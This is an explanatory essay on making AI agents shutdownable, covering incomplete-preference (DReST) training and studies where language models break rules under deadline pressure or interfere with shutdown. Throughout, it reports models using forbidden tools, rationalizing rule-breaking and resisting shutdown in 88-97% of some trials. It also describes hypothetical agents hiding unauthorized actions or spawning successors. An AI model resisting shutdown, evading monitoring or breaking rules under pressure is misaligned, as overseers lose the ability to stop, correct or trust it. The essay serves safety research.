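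Thornley's 2024 paper contains a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind it, which in plain words are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
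- It is indifferent to changes in the odds between outcomes that it values equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would do at the next step and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Even a slight preference is enough because, under the last assumption, the agent has no reason of its own to leave the button alone.

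Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because the agent cares about people's wishes. The theorem describes an agent whose goals and beliefs give it no reason to heed such a request, so it doesn't show that capable agents will resist one.

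A designer could try to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley thinks this may be hard to do reliably, because what counts as tampering depends on human judgement. For example, the manager might let the invoice agent keep running because it works well or because it has deceived her, and only the deception would count as tampering. The length of a run is much easier to measure.

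Another idea is to make the agent value stopping and continuing exactly equally, but a small change can upset that balance. Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between stopping at two with 400 matched invoices and stopping at six with 800. It prefers 801 invoices to 800, so one more invoice by six gives it a reason to keep running. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that the theorems on this problem assume complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, so any small improvement breaks a tie. People's preferences often seem incomplete. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers may still be undecided after one employer offers an extra hundred dollars.

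### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. The agent should prefer some runs to others of the same length. For example, it should prefer finishing 801 invoices by six o'clock to finishing 800 by then. But it should have no preference between any two runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

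"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that could pick its own stopping time would therefore pick one at random, then do the best work it could in the time available.

This randomness is meant to lead to neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything to change the odds between different run lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent that chose run lengths at random would also be neutral. Choosing at random but also making sacrifices to influence the run length would be like deciding to toss a coin and then paying to bias it.

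Suppose the invoice agent starts at ten in the evening and matches 100 invoices an hour. The manager will stop it at either two or six in the morning. The agent can spend six minutes revoking her access, which makes the early stop much less likely but takes time in which it could have matched ten invoices.

| Action | Chance of a stop at two | Invoices if stopped at two | Invoices if stopped at six | Expected invoices |
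|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her access alone | 90% | 400 | 800 | 440 |
| Revoke her access | 10% | 390 | 790 | 750 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of invoices revokes the manager's access, because the only advantage of doing so is a better chance of a longer run, and that agent gives the chance enough weight. But leaving her access alone gives ten more invoices than revoking it, whichever stopping time occurs. One action timestep-dominates another if both leave the same stopping times possible, and the first does at least as well for each of them and better for at least one. An agent that never chooses a dominated action leaves the manager's access alone, because it gives no weight to the better chance of a longer run.

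The table also shows why a POST agent would not, in practice, choose at random whether to resist. Neither action guarantees when the agent will stop, but both have the same possible stopping times, and one action is better for each of those times, so the agent prefers it. The agent would choose at random if one action guaranteed a stop at two and the other a stop at six.

The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always takes something away from the agent's task. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because the agent can't use the same time and computing power for both resistance and the task. Operators can help by making resistance take more resources.

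### Investing for later

An agent that gives no weight to its chance of running longer can still invest in work that pays off later. Suppose the invoice agent could spend two hours building a table of supplier names and then match 160 invoices an hour. It would have matched 320 by two o'clock instead of 400, but 960 by six instead of 800. Neither plan dominates the other, so timestep dominance permits either.

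Thornley fills this gap with a stronger rule, which he derives from POST and some further conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given a run of length l, and each sum covers all the possible lengths. If each invoice counts equally whenever the run ends, the table scores 320 + 960 = 1,280 and immediate matching scores 400 + 800 = 1,200, so the agent builds the table. It behaves like an agent that is certain it can't affect when it will stop.

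The rule allows the agent to invest, but doesn't ensure that the investment is worthwhile. If the actual chance of a stop at two is 90%, building the table yields 384 invoices on average, while immediate matching yields 440. The designer can correct for this by giving more weight to the earlier stopping time. But the weights are part of the agent's utilities, so they will stay the same if the manager begins to stop the agent at different times.

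Neutrality can also make an agent reckless. Suppose skipping the required approvals lets the agent match 20 more invoices by either stopping time, but makes the manager almost certain to stop it at two. The agent skips them because it would match 420 invoices instead of 400 if stopped at two, and 820 instead of 800 if stopped later. Thornley accepts this drawback and replies that people can stop the agent and retrain it to value the approvals. That works if the damage in the meantime is small, but retraining won't recover money already paid to a fraudster.

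An agent that ignores the risk of shutdown can still protect itself from other problems, such as crashes. The designer can define the length of a run by when the shutdown signal arrives. A crash at three o'clock then leaves the run's length unchanged but stops the agent from working for the rest of it, so the agent has a reason to prevent the crash.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train agents with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times and gets less reward for choosing a run length it has already chosen often. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices.

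Thornley and colleagues use small grids in which the agent collects coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown by a few steps, so the agent chooses between a shorter and a longer run by avoiding the button or walking over it. Cullen and colleagues give the reward for collecting a coin of value c as

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

The symbols mean:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- i is the number of the current attempt.
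- a is how many earlier attempts had the run length the agent has now chosen.
- k is the number of run lengths available.
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

Dividing by m puts short and long runs on the same scale, so the agent doesn't favour the longer run merely because it offers more coins. The exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length minus the number of times it would have chosen it if it had divided its attempts equally. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer run in its first four attempts. On the fifth, another long run earns 0.9² = 0.81 times the normal reward, while a short one earns 0.9^(−2) ≈ 1.23 times.

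A series of two attempts shows why the agent learns to choose at random. If the agent collects everything it can, it earns 1 on the first attempt. On the second, it earns 0.949 if it chooses the same length again and 1.054 if it chooses the other length. An agent that always chooses the same length therefore earns 1.949 in total. Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know which attempt it is on. The best it can do is choose each length half the time, for an average total of 2.001.

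Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one attempt, a policy that maximizes the expected DReST reward chooses all available lengths equally often and collects as much as possible in each. The method also works with policy-gradient training, for which safe interruptibility offers no general guarantee.

### Results in gridworlds

The experiments measure two things. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length,

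−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two. The usefulness score is the value the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, averaged over its choices.

Thornley and colleagues trained twenty agents on a single grid, ten with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues then used the standard training algorithms PPO and A2C to train neural networks on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 new ones.

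| Test | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| New grids, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| New grids, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were also more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. DReST agents also learned to collect coins about as fast as ordinary agents, even though they had to repeat each grid 32 times.

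The value of m may be unknown outside a gridworld, so in another test Thornley and colleagues left it out of the reward and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The neutrality score was above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. But an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time also scores 0.5. Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent should still be unwilling to give anything up to change the odds further.

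### Results in language models

The first version of the work by Cullen and colleagues included a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions where it could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. A model with ordinary training chose to do so 91% of the time, and one with DReST training did so 47% of the time. A model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would also do so about half the time.

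A later version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, has a better test. Each training question offers a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, and the outcome of each choice is certain. After training on 2,048 of these questions, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the good short run and the good long run almost equally often on new kinds of task, and almost never chose a bad one.

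The models then answered 500 questions of a kind they had not trained on, similar to the choice about the manager's access. In these questions, influencing the shutdown time raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible run length.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer, before and after |
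|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Random answering can't explain this result, because Qwen's probability fell well below 50% and Llama's, which was already below 50%, fell further. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence its shutdown, and Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it sampled its answers in the usual way. Always taking the model's most likely answer would nearly eliminate the problem on these questions.

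Control questions suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen tended to choose to influence shutdown when this raised its score for every run length, and showed little preference when it left those scores unchanged, as the theory predicts. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every run length. It may have learned to leave shutdown times alone in general, which is safe in these questions but is not neutrality.

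These are small models answering questions about imaginary runs. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate computers, where any resistance would take the form of actions.

The training also covers only tasks in which the agent's choice determines exactly how long it runs. If someone else might stop the agent, the same reward could teach it to resist. Suppose the invoice agent chooses the longer run at random and builds its table of suppliers. If the manager stops it at two, it has matched 320 invoices out of a possible 400, so its reward before the discount for repetition is 0.8. If it runs until six, it has matched 960 out of 960 and earns 1. Revoking the manager's access would therefore raise its reward. The proposal relies on agents learning neutrality from choices with certain outcomes and keeping it when outcomes are uncertain. The results for Qwen are some evidence that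 this can happen.

### Resistance as a side effect

A neutral agent can still prevent its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests having several independent ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Concealment is a harder case because it can help with the task itself. Suppose the invoice agent makes an unauthorized payment that closes fifty invoices, and the manager would reverse the payment if she knew. Hiding it keeps those invoices closed whether the agent stops at two or at six. It also makes her less likely to stop the agent. Neutrality doesn't discourage this, because the agent has a reason to hide the payment at every run length. Several shutdown buttons don't help either if nobody sees a reason to press them.

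The same problem arises with successors. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent won't launch other agents if doing so helps it at every run length. It adds that the easiest successor for an agent to create would be a copy of itself, which would also be neutral. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide its successors merely to avoid shutdown, so people would probably notice them. This is less reassuring if the agent has another reason to hide them.

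A subtler problem comes from judging each run length separately. Suppose half the nights are quiet and half are busy. On quiet nights, the agent always runs until six and matches 200 invoices. On busy nights, it matches 400 by two or 800 by six, but 80% of the time the manager stops it at two. Among the runs that reach six, the average is 300 invoices. Before it knows which kind of night it will be, the agent could set up a helper that blocks the manager on busy nights only, so that she stops it at two only 20% of the time. More of the runs that reach six would then be busy ones, and their average would rise to 467. The average for runs that end at two would still be 400. An agent that adds up these averages would set up the helper even if doing so meant matching slightly fewer invoices.

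Soares and colleagues identified this behaviour, called managing the news, in an earlier proposal for shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent has to commit to resisting in advance, because it would no longer benefit from resisting once it knew what kind of night it was. Operators can try to make such commitments difficult, but an agent that can schedule a script may be able to make them easily.

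### Thorstad's safety tax

DReST agents had higher usefulness scores than ordinary agents on new grids. Thorstad argues that these scores don't reflect a large loss of ability, because they measure an agent only against what was possible in a run of the length it chose.

Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random and collects every coin in the run it chooses has a perfect usefulness score, but averages 50.5 coins, compared with 100 for an agent that always takes the long run. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, because the long run can offer any number of them. As a share of the coins in the long run, the loss stays below half with two run lengths, but could approach 90% with ten.

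He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise overlooks how its actions affect how long it will run, even when a longer run would do people more good.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total value of the coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use this measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. They also expect that a deployed agent, unlike one in a gridworld, would rarely be able to fix the length of its run, so it would seldom choose a length at random, and it could still invest for later. They have not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

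Even if they are, part of the tax remains. Suppose the invoice agent could finish the night's work by seven, and the manager would let it continue if it asked. Asking takes a few seconds and gains only a longer run, which a neutral agent doesn't value, so it doesn't ask. The manager can avoid this loss by checking on the agent herself and extending the run. The tax is therefore small when people decide how long an agent runs, and larger when they want the agent to judge how much time a job deserves.

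### Ranking obedience above the task

An agent may also care how long it runs, provided it cares more about obeying. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in a strict order:

1. defer to people, including when they want it to stop,
2. preserve their access to the off switch,
3. tell the truth,
4. avoid large side effects, and
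5. do the task.

The weights on these objectives are so far apart that success at a lower one can't make up for a failure at a higher one. For example, if a night's invoices are worth at most 1,000 points, cutting off the manager's access must carry a penalty of more than 1,000. The agent cares about tampering in itself, so the last assumption of Thornley's theorem doesn't hold for this design. The design also avoids the loss Thorstad describes, because the agent may ask for more time and use it.

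Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible in a one-round version of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. The guarantee is weaker for agents that act over many steps and can create other agents. If training captures each objective with only a small error and the agent plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates a safety requirement stays below a calculable limit.

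Those errors are hard to keep small. Training has to teach the agent what counts as deference and what counts as access to the switch. Thornley hoped to avoid such judgements by rewarding something as simple as the length of a run.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate these requirements. But an efficient randomized check is possible over a fixed number of steps. A time limit can therefore make an agent's safety easier to verify, even if the agent cares how long it runs.

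## Do deadlines and unfinished tasks make models break rules?

A time limit may make an agent less careful as well as less productive. Suppose the invoice agent learns at 5:40 that it has twenty minutes left to match 60 invoices, each of which needs the clerk's approval. It can leave some unfinished, ask for more time or skip the approvals. An agent that loses reward by waiting has a reason to skip checks, but language models may not behave this way, and several groups have tested whether they do.

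### Raising the pressure step by step

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how often models use a forbidden tool when the permitted one doesn't work. Each of its 979 scenarios gives a model a job, such as a security audit, and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, so the model can't do real harm. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or taking control of other agents.

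The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so changing its request won't help. It can keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the harmful tool, which is the only way to finish the job. After a first round without pressure, the model receives up to twelve messages urging it to complete the job, and has up to twelve turns to act after each message.

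The messages apply one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model itself, offers of power, or weaker supervision. Each kind has five components, and Sehwag and colleagues wrote eleven levels for each, from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The messages use levels 1 to 9. For the time remaining, level 1 is a deadline more than six months away and level 9 is one less than an hour away. At higher levels of time pressure, the task is also more urgent, delay has worse consequences, more resources are on offer and progress reports are due more often. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to board members.

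The appendix lists another time measure, reducing the time allowed for the task, as a component of scarce resources. The main list of components has memory instead, so the benchmark gives no clear result for reduced time limits.

### How much of the effect is due to the deadline?

The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | Average of all six kinds |
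|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Average of twelve models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 46.9% |

The models broke the rule against using the harmful tool even though they could state it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised its average use under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the instructions still forbade it and described the same consequences.

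These figures don't isolate the effect of a deadline, because every pressure message mentions one that is getting closer. This may be one reason the six kinds of pressure have similar averages, from 42.8% to 49.0%. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash read that it had 96 hours left and that unauthorized actions had a 9% chance of detection. It cited both facts before using the forbidden tool.

The pressured runs are also longer, which gives a model more chances to break the rule. If GPT-4o had kept its initial rate of 4.7% in each of thirteen rounds, it would have used the harmful tool in about 47% of runs, almost exactly the actual rate. But GPT-4o used the tool in about 10% of runs in the round after the first message, twice its initial rate, which suggests that the messages also had an effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, half the actual rate. A control group with equally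 long runs and neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of run length.

Time pressure doesn't explain the early failures well. On average, 23% of a model's harmful choices came in the round after the first message, when the deadline was more than six months away. Fewer than 4% came after the last two messages, when it was less than an hour away. Part of this difference is because the most susceptible runs had already ended. Still, a model with six months left isn't short of time, so it may have been reacting to the repeated demand or the broken tool.

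### When following the rule means failing the task

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, trace rule-breaking to the pressure that builds as an agent discovers it can't both follow the rules and succeed at its task. In their account, this conflict can come from a time limit, a broken tool or an insistent user. The agent then begins to treat the rule as negotiable and writes a justification for breaking it.

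In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. It searches the train timetables, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, and checks the alternatives. It then decides to book a flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. When the request contains no urgent language, the agent declines and explains that no permitted route exists. This is only one case, but it is better evidence about urgency than the PropensityBench averages because the agent faced the same obstacle with and without the urgent language.

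Jiang and Tang tested five models on adapted versions of three existing benchmarks and on a medical scenario. GPT-4o followed 71% of the rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang interpret this as a strategic trade of safety for success. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed fewer rules under high pressure (47% instead of 69%) and also succeeded less often, as did two other models.

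Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o rate how far each model's written reasoning rationalized rule-breaking, from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o scored 4.6. They conclude that small models tend to lose track of rules in a long run, while more capable ones rationalize breaking them. The scores are weak evidence, since a written justification may not be the real cause of a choice and GPT-4o was judging its own reasoning. But asking GPT-4o to criticize its plan before acting didn't help. Under high pressure, it followed 53% of the rules with this step and 55% without it.

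### Asking a superior

Some models respond to pressure by passing the decision to a person. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 workplace scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. The model could follow the rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior. GPT-5 referred 31.3% of cases without added pressure and 54% to 72% with it, depending on the kind of pressure.

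Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, by contrast, broke the rule in 68% to 76% of cases even without added pressure. Offering a personal reward, such as a bonus, made the leading models less likely to break the rule, but made people who answered the same questions more likely to break it.

Kawarada and colleagues list "escalate" as one of three possible answers, which makes it easy to choose, and none of their five kinds of pressure involves time. Asking a superior is harder when the deadline will pass before the reply comes. If the clerk needs half an hour to answer, the invoice agent can't ask for her approval at 5:40 and still finish by six. Some models do give up in that position. In the PropensityBench scenarios, GPT-4o abandoned the task at about half of the pressure levels, though a new message then urged it to continue.

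### Targets that keep rising

A performance target can also encourage models to break rules when no one has asked them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, such as setting wages and trading shares. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

In one set of cases, a rule limited how much of an asset the agent could hold. When the agent had only a target for investment returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions. When the user explicitly asked for a trade above the limit, none of the eight models made it. An explicit request to break a rule may act as a warning in a way that a target does not.

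Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with memory of earlier periods, and compared rising targets with fixed ones. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as the targets rose. A deadline can have a similar effect if the work stays the same while the time left shrinks, because the agent has to work faster and faster to finish. A test that ends after a few steps would miss violations that begin later.

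### A shutdown in the middle of a task

An agent can also break a rule to keep running. According to formal arguments about shutdown, an agent will resist if stopping would keep it from finishing a task it values. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested for this in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, the model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, and partway through it was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

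Thorstad reports the following rates for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Instruction about shutdown | Share of trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 88% to 95% across the three models |
| Comply with it | GPT-5: 0%; o3: 2%; Grok 4: 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | Grok 4: 67% |
| Give it priority over every other instruction | Grok 4: 2% |

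Models were also less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, and it is awkward for companies because they usually put their safety rules in the system prompt. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

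Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, all the trials used one kind of task, and most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4. He also finds the high rates of resistance without an instruction to allow shutdown unsurprising, because the models had been asked to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. For an ordinary company, though, those rates may be the most relevant, because a manager who asks an agent to match 1,000 invoices may not think to tell it to allow shutdown.

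### Google DeepMind's reply

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of this experiment run by Palisade Research, Schlatter and colleagues' group. The team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

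| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The first two percentages aren't comparable with the rates Schlatter and colleagues found, because Google DeepMind counted even a harmless delay, such as trying to save the answers, as non-compliance.

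Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The successful instruction also combined two changes, giving shutdown priority and requiring the model to keep requesting problems. The second was added because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the right way to accept a shutdown. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

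Palisade Research's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested those instructions in its version of the experiment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. It sees the results more as evidence that models could cause accidents by misreading what people want than as evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

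### Self-preservation, unclear priorities or trained persistence

A model that valued its own survival should resist shutdown after finishing its task, and resist harder when a newer model is about to replace it. The three models did neither in these tests. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in them, but they could still have a mild preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions. They may also have doubted that the threat was real. Among the runs in which Gemini did not comply immediately, 33% of those with no instruction about shutdown and 89% of those with one included reasoning that considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

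Google DeepMind prefers the explanation that the model has two conflicting instructions and it's unclear which matters more. In the online discussion of its results, one reader objected that the original warning was clear enough, and that someone who had agreed to let a stranger take their pen during a maths quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up a key will end the game may think the announcement is another puzzle.

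A third possibility is that training has made models persistent. Developers reward models for completing tasks, so a model may try to work around any obstacle unless an instruction clearly tells it not to. Another reader argued that the theory predicts this behavior, since the model resists shutdown in order to reach its goal. On this view, a clear instruction works only because the model currently gives more weight to following instructions than to reaching its goal, and training on longer tasks will strengthen the tendency to resist. A member of the team answered that if a model's goals come from its instructions, people can also limit those goals through instructions. A goal that the model carried from one task to another would be more dangerous.

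The experiments can't show whether models resist shutdown because their priorities are unclear or because training made them persistent. Both explanations predict that a model will comply when shutdown has clear priority or the work is done. One reader suggested a better test, in which shutdown conflicts with a goal the model learned through further training instead of from the prompt. Comparing the same model before and after training on long tasks would also help.

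Some older evidence suggests that training matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper also cautions that choosing to keep running in its own multiple-choice test doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

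The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, had the lowest overall rates of rule-breaking in the tests by Ling and colleagues (10.7% and 8.5%). More capable models have since replaced them, but the problem persists. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases of its agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. We can't calculate a failure rate from incidents like these or use them to separate the possible causes.

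### Limits the agent doesn't know about

In all these experiments, the models reacted to text about a deadline or a coming shutdown. In the PropensityBench scenarios, the months and hours passed only in the messages. Models that panic when a user tells them to answer faster are also reacting to text. The experiments therefore show how models behave when people tell them that time is short, but they provide little evidence about limits that software enforces silently.

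A silent limit gives the agent no reason to hurry or to resist being stopped in advance. If the company's software ends the process at six and the agent doesn't know this, it won't skip approvals at 5:40 to finish in time. But it also can't prioritize the most valuable invoices or prepare to stop. Silent limits therefore suit interruptible algorithms but not contract algorithms.

Jiang and Tang come closest to testing what happens when an agent isn't told about its deadline. Their design, called pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. Under high pressure, it raised the share of rules followed from 47% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 55% to 56% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 35% for Qwen3-32B. Because the design hides tool failures as well as deadlines, these results don't show the effect of hiding a deadline alone.

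Even if a company doesn't tell an agent its time limit, the agent could work it out if it can read the scheduling software's settings or the logs of earlier runs that all ended at six. A company also can't control everything others tell its agent. A supplier, for example, might impatiently interrupt the agent and press it to skip steps in a careful plan, as a simulated client does in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents.

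A company could instead make the limit part of the task. For example, it could replace "match all 1,000 invoices", which conflicts with a stop at six, with "match as many as you can by six and list the rest". The agent would then have finished its job when the time runs out, much like the models that complied after completing their maths problems. Software can still enforce the cut-off in case the agent ignores it. The new wording doesn't cover an interruption at two, so the instructions should also tell the agent that a request to stop takes priority and explain how to comply.

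None of these studies compared agents that were told about a limit with agents that had the same limit but weren't told. A company could test this by ending every run at six, telling only half of its agents beforehand, and counting the skipped approvals and usable results in each group.

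## Does bounding each run bound the agent?

If the company stops its invoice agent at six every morning and restarts it every evening with the previous night's notes, each run meets its deadline, but the agent may work for years. Developers now build many agents this way, partly because customers want help with work that takes longer than one run.

### The demand for longer work

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best score was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the score was doubling about every 3.6 months. At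 that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

Estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain, and Kinniment and colleagues note that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated score of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had too few long tasks to separate the best models. The scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which lies above the 2-to-30-minute range.

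Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of task length on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks that models managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

Task length also doesn't measure how long a model runs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or programs could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a night of invoices is mostly a short task repeated many times, and the company can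 easily split it into short runs. Splitting is harder when each step depends on the ones before. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

*Long-running Agents*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes between long tasks, processes that run for hours or days, and agents with an identity that outlives any single task. A deadline for each run limits how long the process lasts but not how long the identity persists.

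OpenAI has tested a design that goes further, a "Persistent mode" for its coding agent, Codex, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which quotes Wired. The existing modes stop after a few minutes or hours even if the task is unfinished, but in the new one Codex would "continue working until put to sleep". Codex is instructed not to treat answering the user's request as the end of its work, and to create follow-up tasks for itself, which it can pursue across sessions. OpenAI confirmed the test but had no immediate plan to release the mode, according to the Chinese news report *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

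In Google DeepMind's experiment, the models complied with every shutdown request that came after they had finished their maths problems. An agent that always has a follow-up task never reaches that point. The instructions for Persistent mode also specify that the mode doesn't expand what Codex may do and that Codex needs the user's approval before it alters anything outside the user's own system. These limits are sensible, but models have broken explicit instructions in other tests, so software should enforce the limits too.

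### Agents that sleep between runs

An always-on agent is in fact asleep most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a cycle of four steps:

1. An event arrives, such as a message from another program or the start of a scheduled task.
2. The event wakes the agent, which does one stretch of work, called a run.
3. The agent saves information about what happened.
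4. The agent goes back to sleep until the next event.

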